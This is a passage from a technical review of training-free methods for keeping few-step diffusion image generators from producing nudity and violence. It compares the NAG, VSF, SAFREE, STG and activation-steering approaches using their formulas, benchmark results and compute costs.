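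$$(1, 0) - 0.5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, -0.4)$$

The second number now steers the image away from nudity, but the first has dropped from 1 to 0.7, so NASA has also weakened the signal for the person the user asked for.

Nguyen and colleagues use a strength of 0.1 for students of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.2 for students of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.5 for students of PixArt-α. Image quality suffers if the strength is too high. NASA nearly always removed the unwanted feature in the small one-step test where plain CFG never did.

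### NAG limits the correction

Chen and colleagues object that nothing restrains NASA's subtraction. It can push the features outside the range the network met in training, and later layers then produce broken images. Their alternative, Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG), starts with the same extrapolation as CFG but applies it to the attention output:

$$\tilde Z = Z^+ + \phi\,(Z^+ - Z^-)$$

NAG then measures how much larger the result has become, using the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values. If the ratio $R$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, NAG scales the result down to the threshold:

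$$R = \frac{\|\tilde Z\|_1}{\|Z^+\|_1}, \qquad \hat Z = \frac{\min(R, \tau)}{R}\,\tilde Z$$

Finally, it blends the capped result back towards the positive output:

$$Z^{\text{NAG}} = \alpha\,\hat Z + (1-\alpha)\,Z^+$$

For FLUX, Chen and colleagues recommend $\phi = 4$, $\tau = 2.5$ and $\alpha = 0.25$. In the example, extrapolation gives $(2.6, -3.2)$, which has an L1 norm of 5.8, compared with 1 for $Z^+$. The cap shrinks this to about $(1.12, -1.38)$, and the blend gives about $(1.03, -0.34)$. The push away from nudity is slightly weaker than NASA's, but the person stays at almost full strength.

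Together, the cap and the blend limit the size of the correction. With the FLUX settings, the L1 norm of the output is at most $0.25 \times 2.5 + 0.75 = 1.375$ times that of $Z^+$. Raising the scale therefore has less and less effect. In the example, the output approaches about $(0.96, -0.42)$ as the scale goes to infinity.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the cap and the blend are necessary by removing them. Without them, image quality fell quickly once the scale passed 5, while the full method kept structure and colour intact at a scale of 20. They chose the L1 norm because they believe it protects small values that carry subtle meaning. But the cap multiplies every value by the same factor, so the choice of norm only affects how much the output shrinks. *RadAG* (2026), which steers images towards higher scores from a reward model, adopts the cap and the blend for its attention guidance.

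### VSF varies the correction across the image

NASA and NAG apply the same strength to every patch. Guo and Du wanted a method that corrects strongly where the unwanted content is appearing and leaves the rest of the image alone, which SLD attempts with its element-wise scale. Their Value Sign Flip (VSF) puts both prompts into a single attention operation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

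$$Z^{\text{VSF}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^+, K^-]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V^+\\ -s\,V^-\end{bmatrix}$$

VSF leaves the negative prompt's keys unchanged, so the word "umbrella" still matches the patches where an umbrella is forming. VSF then flips the sign of the word's value, which cancels the umbrella, much as noise-cancelling headphones cancel sound by playing an inverted wave.

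Guo and Du prove that this equals a weighted subtraction. If $W$ is the share of a patch's attention that falls on the positive prompt, then

$$Z^{\text{VSF}} = W\,Z^+ - s\,(1-W)\,Z^-$$

In the example with strength $s = 1$, a patch that matches both tokens equally well splits its attention equally between them, and the result is $(0.2, -0.4)$. A patch that gives the negative token only a tenth of its attention gets $(0.84, -0.08)$, which is close to the original $(1, 0)$. The correction therefore scales with the attention each patch gives the negative token at each layer and step.

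Two of Guo and Du's tests support this account. With "umbrella" as the negative prompt, attention to it was strongest above people's heads, where umbrellas appeared without suppression. They also tested a simpler version that reverses the whole text embedding before it enters the network. This had almost no effect, probably because it also reverses the keys, so the negative prompt no longer matches the patches it should correct.

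VSF as written above suits models with dedicated cross-attention layers. In the joint attention of SD3.5 and FLUX, every token can attend to every other, so the reversed values would leak into the positive prompt, and the negative prompt would partly cancel itself.

Guo and Du solve this by duplicating the negative prompt. The original keeps its normal values, and the network updates it from layer to layer like any other text. The copy has reversed values and supplies no queries, so it only affects other tokens. Masks then block the unwanted connections:

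| | Image | Positive prompt | Original negative prompt | Reversed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image draws on | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive prompt draws on | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Original negative prompt draws on | Yes | No | Yes | No |

At the next layer, the software makes a new reversed copy from the updated original, so the original can gather information from the image about what to suppress, while the reversed values affect only the image. When Guo and Du removed the masks, the images stopped following the positive prompt at much lower levels of suppression.

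Two smaller adjustments protect image quality. Text encoders fill unused positions with padding tokens, and reversing these damages the image badly, so VSF drops them from the negative prompt. The negative prompt can do harm even at a strength of zero, because it still takes attention from everything else. In the two-number example, a patch that gives the negative prompt half its attention would end up with $(0.5, 0)$. Guo and Du therefore subtract a small bias, usually 0.2, from the match between the image and the reversed copy, which cuts the copy's weight by about 18% before the softmax rescales the shares.

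FLUX.1 schnell needed a further change, so Guo and Du first exaggerate the negative prompt's embedding by extrapolating it away from an average padding embedding, with a factor of 8. After finishing their work, they learned that NegPiP, a community extension for Stable Diffusion, already used a similar approach.

### Computing cost

Nguyen and colleagues report that NASA increases the number of arithmetic operations by only 1.89%, while CFG doubles it. Running times are less favorable, particularly for models with joint attention. The table gives seconds per image, or per clip for Wan 2.1, an open video generator. Times from different studies were measured on different hardware.

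| Model and steps | Measured by | No guidance | CFG | NASA | NAG | VSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, 4 | Chen and colleagues | 2.11 | – | – | 3.75 | – |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo, 8 | Guo and Du | 2.14 | 4.28 (estimated) | 2.89 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| FLUX.1 dev, 28 | Ko and colleagues | 25.59 | 50.39 | 47.88 | 45.02 | 29.45 |
| Wan 2.1 (1.3B), 8 | Guo and Du | 23.10 | 46.20 (estimated) | – | 25.58 | 22.70 |
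| Wan 2.1 (1.3B), 4 | He and colleagues | – | – | 22.14 | 22.25 | 21.91 |

On FLUX.1 dev, NASA and NAG save only 5% and 11% of CFG's running time, respectively. With joint attention, processing a second text means repeating much of the image computation. Wan uses dedicated cross-attention, where a second text adds little work, and the differences between the methods nearly disappear.

VSF should need the least compute, since it lengthens the token sequence by less than 0.2% and needs one attention operation. On SD3.5 Large Turbo, it was no faster than the others because the fastest attention software does not support arbitrary masks. Better software could fix this.

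An operator can also save time by applying NAG only at the start. On FLUX.1 schnell, Chen and colleagues used it only in the first of four steps, which cut the time from 3.75 to 2.95 seconds with almost identical quality scores. The first step of a distilled model fixes most of the image, so early guidance makes sense for changes to layout, but guidance in later steps improved fine detail in some of their examples.

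### Image quality

Chen and colleagues compared images generated with and without NAG on seven models that take between one and 25 steps. The prompts were captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, and ImageReward predicts how much people would like the image. A lower FID is better.

| Model | Steps | CLIP score | FID | ImageReward |
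|---|---|---|---|---|
| NitroSD-Realism | 1 | 31.8 → 32.4 | 26.21 → 23.98 | 0.847 → 0.948 |
| SANA-Sprint | 2 | 31.4 → 31.9 | 30.29 → 28.31 | 1.008 → 1.075 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 4 | 31.4 → 32.0 | 25.47 → 24.46 | 1.029 → 1.099 |
| DMD2-SDXL | 4 | 31.6 → 32.2 | 24.79 → 23.32 | 0.876 → 0.960 |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 8 | 31.4 → 31.8 | 29.97 → 29.81 | 0.944 → 1.118 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 8 | 31.1 → 31.8 | 27.01 → 24.99 | 0.730 → 0.842 |
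| FLUX.1 dev | 25 | 30.9 → 31.5 | 31.04 → 28.11 | 1.066 → 1.166 |

Every score improved on every model. In a user study on FLUX.1 schnell, votes for NAG exceeded votes against it by 34 percentage points on visual appeal and 25 on fit with the prompt.

Every result in the table used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", so the results show that a second text can steer these models without ruining the image, which plain CFG could not do. The table does not test whether NAG removes an object, let alone nudity that the prompt calls for.

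NASA's quality gains are smaller. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar negative prompt, with terms such as "worst quality" and "bad anatomy", and scored one-step models with HPSv2, another predictor of human preference. NASA raised the scores, which were between 26 and 31, by 0.01 to 0.64 points. On one of these models, CFG at a scale of 2.5 lowered the score by 3.61 points, while NASA raised it by 0.06. Chen and colleagues compared NASA and NAG on three SDXL-type models, and NAG scored better on every measure.

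*Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) introduces another form of attention guidance, which beat NAG on every measure of quality on a four-step version of SDXL.

### Strength and stability

Chen and colleagues found that NASA was unstable on FLUX.1 schnell even at low strength, producing unnatural textures and broken images. Nguyen and colleagues had shown good results with NASA on the same model. The implementation could explain the different results, since NASA's original code was not public and Guo and Du had to write their own version.

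Ko and colleagues used that version on FLUX.1 schnell at a strength of 0.25 and had a vision-language model rate the images from 1 to 5. Average quality was 4.48 without guidance, 4.45 with NAG, 4.07 with NASA and 2.46 with CFG. NASA lowered quality noticeably, but far less than CFG did on the same prompts. This difference is some of the clearest evidence that moving the subtraction into attention helps.

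Guo and Du argue that the restraints that keep NAG stable also weaken suppression. (They describe a high $\alpha$ as a tight restraint, but in the formula a lower $\alpha$ is tighter.) The ceiling calculated above supports their criticism, as does one of Chen and colleagues' own tests. With $\alpha$ at 0.125, the default for SD3.5 Large, NAG failed to fully remove a red tone that the negative prompt named.

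An operator can loosen the restraints. Guo and Du raised the scale to 11, the cap to 5 and the blend to 0.5, which changes the example's $(1.03, -0.34)$ to $(1.45, -1.55)$. On SD3.5 Large Turbo, these settings suppressed more of the unwanted content, but image quality, rated from 0 to 1 by a language model, fell from 0.968 to 0.901. Guo and Du consider images rated below 0.9 visibly degraded.

In Guo and Du's sweep of settings, VSF also lost quality, but only at a much stronger level of suppression than NAG or NASA did. When they raised VSF's strength from 3.3 to 3.8, quality fell from 0.986 to 0.952, and the share of images that followed the positive prompt fell from 98% to 87%.

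These ratings probably overstate VSF's quality. The language model scored VSF higher on quality than default NAG, but when people rated 20 images per method, NAG scored 0.895 and VSF 0.823. VSF also did poorly in Ko and colleagues' tests on FLUX. On FLUX.1 dev, the quality rating fell from 4.73 to 3.90, and the prompt-fit rating fell from 4.69 to 3.38. Guo and Du developed VSF mainly on SD3.5 Large Turbo, and it may need careful tuning for each new model.

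The wording of the negative prompt also affects how the methods compare. He and colleagues tested all three on the same four-step version of Wan, using VBench, a set of video quality measures with a maximum score of 100. With a generic negative prompt about poor quality, VSF scored 64.1, NASA 81.7 and NAG 80.9. When the negative prompt named a specific object, the three had nearly equal visual quality scores.

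A possible cause is the length of the generic prompt. In VSF, positive and negative tokens share one softmax. If one positive token and one negative token match a patch equally well, the negative token gets half the attention. If there are 20 such negative tokens, together they get over 95%. In NASA and NAG, each prompt has its own softmax, so a longer negative prompt does not automatically carry more weight. This would matter for safety because an operator's list of exclusions is likely to be long, as SLD's default text is.

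### When the user asks for the excluded content

Ko and colleagues object to all three methods because the two prompts usually share some content, so subtracting the whole negative output removes part of what the user wanted. They split $Z^-$ into a part that points along $Z^+$ and a part at right angles to it, and subtract only the second part. In the example, the right-angled part is $(0, 0.8)$, so a strength of 0.5 gives $(1, -0.4)$. This pushes away from nudity as much as NASA does but keeps the person at full strength. On FLUX.1 schnell, their method scored 4.39 for quality, slightly below NAG, but suppressed more of the unwanted content.

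This works well when the user doesn't want the excluded content. For a safety filter, the harder case is a user who asks for exactly what the operator has excluded. The two prompts then have nearly the same effect on the relevant patches. In the extreme, $Z^-$ equals $Z^+$, and the formulas give very different results:

| Method | Result for $Z^- = (0.6, 0.8)$ | Result for $Z^- = Z^+ = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
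| No guidance | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| NASA, strength 0.5 | (0.7, −0.4) | (0.5, 0) |
| NAG, FLUX settings | (1.03, −0.34) | (1, 0) |
| VSF, strength 1, half the attention | (0.2, −0.4) | (0, 0) |
| Ko and colleagues, strength 0.5 | (1, −0.4) | (1, 0) |

NAG and the method of Ko and colleagues leave the requested content untouched because they act only on the difference between the negative and positive prompts. NASA weakens that content, and VSF cancels it. Real prompts have many tokens and will rarely match this closely, but He and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this pattern. Their prompts request the object that the negative prompt excludes, and VSF removed it far more often than NASA or NAG did. In Ko and colleagues' tests, where the prompt does not mention the object, VSF was the weakest of the three.

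SLD avoids this weakness on the models it was designed for. It measures its correction from the empty prompt, so the requested content does not cancel out. An operator who replaces SLD with NAG on a few-step model gets a stable negative prompt, but the requested content can then cancel out.

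## The case for steering the prompt embedding or the activations

NAG and the other attention-space methods still process a negative prompt alongside the user's prompt at every step where they act. Other safeguards need only the user's prompt. The text encoder turns that prompt into vectors, called its embedding, once per image, however many steps the model takes. At each step, every layer of the network passes on the numbers it computes, called activations. An operator can alter the embedding or the activations without a second prediction. The argument for doing so is that a safeguard that never used the second branch of classifier-free guidance (CFG) loses nothing when distillation removes that branch.

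Working without CFG removes only one of the obstacles, because a method can still depend on having many steps, for instance to make many small corrections. Some of these methods also modify both the prompt and the unfinished image, and only the prompt operations transfer directly to a four-step model.

### Projecting the prompt away from unsafe text

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start with a list of phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and all combinations of these vectors form the unsafe subspace. SAFREE then looks for the tokens that pull the user's prompt towards this subspace. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the remaining vectors and measures how far the average lies from the subspace. If leaving out a token gives a distance more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens,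 SAFREE flags that token and replaces its vector $p$ with

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_{\text{prompt}}\,(I - P_C)\,p, \qquad P_C = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top$$

The columns of $C$ are the unsafe vectors, so $I - P_C$ removes the component of $p$ in the unsafe subspace. $P_{\text{prompt}}$ then projects the result back onto the space spanned by the prompt's own vectors, so that the network gets an input close to the kind it normally receives.

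Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for a person and the second for nudity. If the flagged token is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the unsafe subspace is the second axis, removing the unsafe part leaves $(0.6, 0)$. When the user asks for exactly what the operator has excluded, NAG's correction shrinks to zero because it depends on the difference between the two prompts. SAFREE's correction depends on the operator's list instead, so it still applies.

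All of this happens before the first step, but SAFREE has two further parts that act during sampling. One is a switch that uses the filtered embedding only up to step

$$t' = 10\cdot\text{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

and the original embedding afterwards. The formula gives values between 5 and 9, so in a four-step run the switch would never turn the filter off.

The other part, latent re-attention, compares the network's features under the filtered and original prompts at each step. Where the filtered prompt strengthens the low frequencies, which carry broad layout and colour, SAFREE weakens them again. This comparison requires the second network evaluation per step that distilled models dropped. In Yoon and colleagues' timing test, SAFREE took 9.85 seconds per image, almost the same as the strongest preset of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD).

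An operator could leave out both parts. Yoon and colleagues tested the projection alone on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using P4D, a set of prompts optimised to get past safeguards. The share of successful attacks fell from 98.7% to 41.7% with the projection alone and to 38.4% with the full method. On a second set of attacks, it fell from 95.7% to 59.7% and 58.5%, respectively. The projection, which needs no sampling steps, therefore provides most of the protection. Image quality was nearly the same with and without the extra parts.

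Re-attention without the switch worsened FID from 36.4 to 42.2. A four-step run would in effect disable the switch, so keeping only the projection looks like the better adaptation. This is still a prediction, because Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, none of which is a few-step model. On the two newer models, the full method cut the success rate of P4D attacks from about 71% to 28%.

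### Recognising and rewriting unsafe prompts

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) checks the prompt before changing anything. Text encoders add a marker at the end of each prompt, and its vector contains information from all the other tokens. When the researchers plotted this one vector for each prompt, ordinary and adversarial prompts formed separate clusters. They then trained a small three-layer network on such vectors to give each prompt a safety score between 0 and 1. They used 19,860 examples and held back about a fifth for testing.

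SafeGuider passes prompts with a safety score above 0.5 to the image generator unchanged. For the rest, it ranks the tokens by how much removing each one improves the score. It then tries removing different combinations of tokens, keeping the six best candidates at each stage. The goal is an embedding with a safety score of at least 0.8 and a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. This procedure does not depend on how the generator works.

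FLUX.1 has two text encoders, so Qi and colleagues reused their recogniser for one and trained a new one for the other. They report that attack success fell from 64.55% to 6.44% on the sexual prompts in I2P and from 96.43% to 0.41% on Ring-A-Bell, another adversarial set. The CLIP score for harmless prompts stayed at 29.00.

These safety figures are less impressive than they look. Qi and colleagues define attack success for separate filters as the share of prompts that get past the filter, and they seem to score SafeGuider the same way. Its attack success on the I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 5.48%, exactly the share that the recogniser let through when it worked alone. If so, the 6.44% for FLUX.1 is the recogniser's miss rate, while the 64.55% for the unprotected model must be based on the images it generated. Neither number measures how often a rewritten prompt still produces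 nudity. Qi and colleagues did examine the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, where SafeGuider reduced explicit content by 83% on I2P and 82% on Ring-A-Bell.

SafeGuider's recogniser takes about 0.04 seconds per prompt. The complete method added about 12 seconds on a setup where generation took 65 seconds. The search takes the same time regardless of the number of generation steps, so on a fast model it could take longer than generating the image. An operator could skip the search and refuse flagged prompts, but SafeGuider would then be an ordinary prompt filter.

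### Adjusting the prompt by looking at the picture

SAFREE's projection and SafeGuider judge only the text, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced many unsafe images from I2P prompts with harmless wording. Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG) also changes the embedding, but it decides how by examining the image that is forming. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from the guess at the finished picture that each prediction implies, which in the flow-matching notation is $\hat x_0 = z - \sigma_t\,v(z,c,t)$. A safety function $g$ scores it, and STG moves the embedding $c$ in the direction that raises the score:

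$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g\big(\hat x_0(z, c)\big)$$

For nudity, $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores. For violence, $g$ is minus the CLIP similarity between the image and the text "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". At each correction, STG decodes the guess into an image, scores it and backpropagates the score through the decoder and the generator to the embedding. The generator then predicts again with the adjusted embedding. STG skips the correction when the unsafe score is below a threshold $\tau$, so lowering $\tau$ leads to more corrections.

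A correction needs only one step, and few-step models have an advantage because their first guess is already clear enough for a detector to score. Na and colleagues show that the error from scoring a blurred guess can grow with the spread of the possible pictures. But few-step models have few steps in which to make corrections.

Na and colleagues tested STG on a four-step latent consistency model (LCM) with 250 violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The similarity score in the table compares each image with the one the model would have produced without STG, and its maximum is 1.

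| Model | Steps | Unsafe rate without STG | Unsafe rate, $\tau = 0.18$ | Similarity | Unsafe rate, $\tau = 0.16$ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50 | 96% | 50% | 0.80 | 23% | 0.80 |
| FLUX.1 | 28 | 89% | 47% | 0.70 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 28 | 88% | 46% | 0.67 | 32% | 0.57 |
| LCM | 4 | 98% | 48% | 0.59 | 20% | 0.48 |

The four-step model, LCM, ended with the lowest unsafe rate of the four, so STG does not need dozens of steps. LCM's images also changed the most. At the middle threshold, all four models had similar unsafe rates, but similarity to the original images ranged from 0.80 for SDXL to 0.59 for LCM. This is probably because LCM takes large steps, so a new embedding in the first or second step can alter the whole composition. Some change is intended, and general quality fell only slightly. On harmless captions, LCM's CLIP score fell from 30.19 to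 29.23 at the lowest threshold.

The LCM test covers only violence, but it has the advantage of using different models to guide the images and to judge them. In STG's main nudity experiments, NudeNet did both, so STG may partly have optimized the images to pass NudeNet. Na and colleagues therefore also checked their nudity results with a second classifier.

Tracing the score back through the generator takes a lot of memory. For four images on Stable Diffusion 1.4, memory use rose from 8.2 to 45.4 gigabytes, or 22.8 at half precision. Depending on the settings, the time rose from 15.8 seconds to between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds at full precision. (The same gradient could adjust the starting noise instead of the embedding.)

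It is hard to rank the older methods from either paper's comparisons because the results disagree so widely. On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, Na and colleagues found that SLD prevented nudity in 76% of cases and SAFREE in only 36%. Yoon and colleagues had earlier found on Ring-A-Bell that SAFREE prevented 89% and SLD's strongest preset 43%. Both groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but differences in prompt selection, detector thresholds and settings could all contribute to the disagreement.

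### Learning a correction from safe and unsafe examples

Activation steering works inside the network. Its simplest form collects the activations of one layer for a set of unsafe prompts and a set of safe ones, then takes the difference between the two averages:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{unsafe}})$$

During generation, the software adds this fixed direction, scaled by $\alpha$, to the layer's activations. The model still makes one prediction per step. An operator can also collect the examples from the distilled model, so differences between its responses and its teacher's matter less.

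A single direction can miss differences that have nothing to do with the average. Suppose that unsafe activations form a wide oval and safe ones a tall oval with the same centre. The averages are equal, so the steering direction is zero. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) use this and similar artificial examples to argue for a curved correction, which they call Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT). A small neural network $T$ learns to move unsafe activations $z_u$ to their safe counterparts $z_s$ while leaving safe ones where they are:

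$$\mathcal{L} = \|z_s - T(z_u)\| + \lambda\,\|z_s - T(z_s)\|$$

This requires pairs of prompts that are nearly identical except for the harmful part. Chrabąszcz and colleagues had a language model write 2,300 pairs covering sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing images. One pair describes a spiderweb tattoo on an elbow, with and without a swastika in the centre.

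At each chosen layer, CAT averages the activations over all tokens, computes a shift for that average, and adds it to every token. A gate can turn the shift off when the average does not resemble the unsafe examples. Chrabąszcz and colleagues steer only the later half of the layers, in both the text encoder and the image network, because steering early layers ruined the images.

They tested CAT on Infinity, which generates images by predicting tokens in sequence, and on the diffusion model Z-Image. A separate classifier, ShieldGemma 2, judged whether the images were unsafe. The CLIP scores come from harmless captions and use a scale up to 1. These are the results for Z-Image:

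| Steering on Z-Image | Unsafe rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.91% | 0.35 |
| Fixed direction | 9.57% | 0.34 |
| Linear transport (scales and shifts each activation) | 2.61% | 0.22 |
| CAT, text encoder and image network | 6.96% | 0.33 |
| CAT, text encoder only | 2.17% | 0.32 |
| CAT, image network only | 35.65% | 0.34 |

Linear transport reached a low unsafe rate largely by ruining the images. CAT avoided that, but its advantage over a fixed direction is small. On the test set of 230 pairs, a tenth of the 2,300, CAT produced 16 unsafe images and the fixed direction produced 22. CAT's 6.96% is also the best result from a sweep of settings, and the effect of strength was erratic. With the same map, the unsafe rate rose from 18.26% at a strength of 0.5 to 26.96% at 0.75, then fell to 6.96% at 1. The best setting on Z-Image used no gate, so the "conditioned" part of the method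 did not contribute to that result.

The last two rows are the most relevant to fast models. On Infinity, good results required steering both the text encoder and the image network, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude is necessary in general. On Z-Image, however, steering the text encoder alone gave a lower unsafe rate than steering both and lowered the CLIP score by 0.01, while steering the image network alone had no benefit. The text encoder runs once, before sampling, so the effect of this version of CAT should not depend on the number of steps. Chrabąszcz and colleagues do not give their step count or state whether they used Z-Image or Z-Image-Turbo, so it is unclear whether they tested it on an eight-step model.

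A gate can also act gradually. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a simple classifier for each layer to estimate the probability $h$ that a token's activation belongs to the unwanted content. They then blend the original and the steered activation:

$$z' = (1-h)\,z + h\,T(z)$$

A token that looks harmless stays almost unchanged, and the correction can vary across the image, whereas CAT applies the same shift everywhere. Chrabąszcz and colleagues concede that averaging may miss unsafe content in a small area. They also argue that gradual scaling, which others developed for language models, can introduce artefacts into images. The classifier adds very little computation and works with any steering map, so an operator could combine it with a fixed direction or with CAT.

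Changing activations still seems to have an effect when the image network runs only once or a few times. NAG changes attention outputs, which are activations, and it improved image quality on FLUX.1 schnell and DMD2-SDXL at four steps and on NitroSD-Realism at one. But those tests only removed blur, which is much easier than overriding a request for nudity.

### Steering Fields still needs extra predictions

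The name of a method does not settle whether it depends on a second branch. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, present their method as a more flexible form of activation steering, but it works on the network's final predictions. At each step, the network makes one prediction for the user's prompt, one for a safe concept such as "clothed" and one for an unsafe concept such as "nude". The two concepts are averages over the embeddings of 50 prompts each. The method then combines the predictions:

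$$v^* = v_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,(v_{\text{safe}} - v_{\text{user}}) - \beta\,(v_{\text{unsafe}} - v_{\text{user}})$$

Without the safe concept, $\alpha$ is 0 and the formula becomes $(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{user}} - \beta\,v_{\text{unsafe}}$, which is CFG with a negative prompt at guidance scale $1+\beta$.

The safe concept matters on a model with guidance in its weights. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the method only adds a multiple of $v_{\text{safe}} - v_{\text{unsafe}}$ to the user's prediction, so it doesn't amplify the user's prompt a second time. The method does not solve the problem of large steps, and it triples the number of evaluations.

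On FLUX.1, Steering Fields reduced the share of images in which NudeNet found nudity from 70.7% to 37.3% on Ring-A-Bell and from 55.7% to 24.4% on P4D. Facchiano and colleagues averaged these results over 64 random seeds, which makes them unusually reliable for this field. ESD, which fine-tunes the model to erase a concept, reduced the shares less, to 41.9% and 31.0%. Steering Fields still left nudity in more than a third of the Ring-A-Bell images.

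### Dependence on CFG and on added training

None of these methods changes the generator's weights, so all of them count as training-free in the usual sense, though SafeGuider, CAT and the gradual gate train a small additional network. An empty cell in the table means there is no test or no stated step count.

| Method | Trains an added part | Where it acts | Needs CFG | Fewest steps tested | Safety result |
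|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE, projection only | No | Prompt embedding, before sampling | No | | P4D attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4: 98.7% → 41.7% |
| SAFREE, full | No | Embedding and image features | No, but compares features under two prompts | | Same test: 98.7% → 38.4% |
| SafeGuider | Yes, recogniser | Prompt embedding, before sampling | No | | Recogniser missed 6.44% of sexual I2P prompts on FLUX.1 |
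| STG | No, uses an existing detector | Prompt embedding, during sampling | No | 4 | Violence on LCM: 98% → 20% |
| CAT | Yes, steering map | Activations in the text encoder and image network | No | | Mixed harms on Z-Image: 33.9% → 7.0% |
| Gradual gate | Yes, classifier per layer | Activations | No | | |
| Steering Fields | No | Final predictions | No, but makes up to two extra predictions per step | | Nudity on FLUX.1, Ring-A-Bell: 70.7% → 37.3% |

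The distinction matters when an operator wants to exclude something new. With SAFREE, the operator only has to add a phrase to the list. STG needs a detector or a short description that CLIP can compare with the image. CAT needs new prompt pairs and further training. Its map is also fitted to one network's activations, so an operator who moves from Z-Image to Z-Image-Turbo may have to retrain the image-side map. The text-side map could still work if both versions use the same text encoder.

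## The case for reward guidance through the starting noise

Safe Text embedding Guidance, a method from Na and colleagues, moves the prompt embedding along the gradient of a safety score. A score can also steer the image directly. This requires neither a negative prompt nor the empty-prompt prediction, so it also works in models with baked-in guidance. Researchers call such a score a reward. It can be any function that turns an image into a number, such as a prediction of how much people would like the picture or, for safety, the negative of a nudity detector's confidence.

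Distilled models are easier to guide through the starting noise than their teachers are. A one-step model produces a finished image in a single evaluation, so software can score that image, adjust the random noise it came from and generate again. This avoids having to correct the image while it forms, which few-step models leave little time to do.

### Correcting the image at each step

Ordinary reward guidance scores the same guess at the finished image as Safe Text embedding Guidance does, but follows the gradient back to the noisy latent instead of the prompt embedding:

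$$g = \nabla_z\, R\big(D(z - \sigma_t\,v(z,c,t)),\, c\big)$$

Here $D$ is the decoder and $R$ the reward. The next step adds a multiple of this gradient to the usual update:

$$z \leftarrow z + (\sigma_{\text{next}} - \sigma_{\text{now}})\,v(z,c,t) + \lambda\,g$$

A gradient is reliable only for small changes, so the method depends on many small corrections, with the network redrawing the image after each one. A 50-step run allows 50 corrections, but a four-step run allows only four, and the network does not process the latent again after the last one. In a one-step run, the network does not process the latent again after the only correction. Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, likewise note that having fewer steps reduces the effect of control during sampling.

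*RadAG* compares several versions of guidance on FLUX.2 klein at four steps, using PickScore, a model of human preference, as the reward. Without guidance, the 4B model scored 22.89. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which applies the update above, raised this only to 23.03, a smaller gain than switching to the 9B model. FreeDoM, which repeats guided steps, reached 24.21. This suggests that having too few corrections is part of the problem, although DPS ran at its original settings and a stronger correction might have done better.

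*RadAG*'s method did best of these, at 25.29. It backpropagates the reward only as far as the attention scores in one late layer, changes them in the direction that lowers the reward, and reruns the network from that layer. It then extrapolates away from this worse prediction, much as classifier-free guidance (CFG) extrapolates away from a negative prompt. Generating an image took 1.86 seconds instead of 0.61.

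This result is relevant to why CFG fails in few-step models. Both predictions come from the same prompt and share most of the computation, so they should stay versions of the same picture. Evidently, subtracting one finished prediction from another can work on a distilled model when the two are close enough. With a nudity score as the reward, the worse prediction would be a slightly more explicit version of the image, but *RadAG* used preference and aesthetic scores for images and, for video, a score for how well the first and last frames match.

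### Optimising the starting noise

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, keep the model and the prompt fixed and adjust only the starting noise $\varepsilon$. Each iteration generates an image, scores it, backpropagates the score through the decoder and the generator, and moves the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \eta\,\nabla_\varepsilon\Big[K(\varepsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\varepsilon, c), c\big)\Big]$$

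$G$ is the generator and decoder together, $\eta$ is the step size, and the $\lambda_i$ are the reward weights. After 50 iterations, the software keeps the highest-scoring image it produced.

The term $K$ stops the noise from drifting away from what the generator met in training. In a space with $d$ dimensions, random noise almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$, and

$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

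is largest at a length of $\sqrt{d-1}$. Eyring and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a reward for a single colour. The optimiser first recoloured the car in the picture and then began on the background, but it never collapsed the image into a solid block of colour.

The full reward combines CLIP's score for how well an image fits the prompt with three models of human preference: PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. The combination guards against reward hacking, in which an image scores well without being good. On SD-Turbo, optimising the CLIP score alone improved the fit with the prompt but lowered a separate aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48. Optimising all four rewards raised the aesthetic score to 5.70.

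The table shows GenEval results for each model running for one step. The times and memory are for 50 iterations on an A100 graphics card.

| Model | GenEval score | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 → 0.62 | 20 | 15 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.54 → 0.65 | 30 | 21 |
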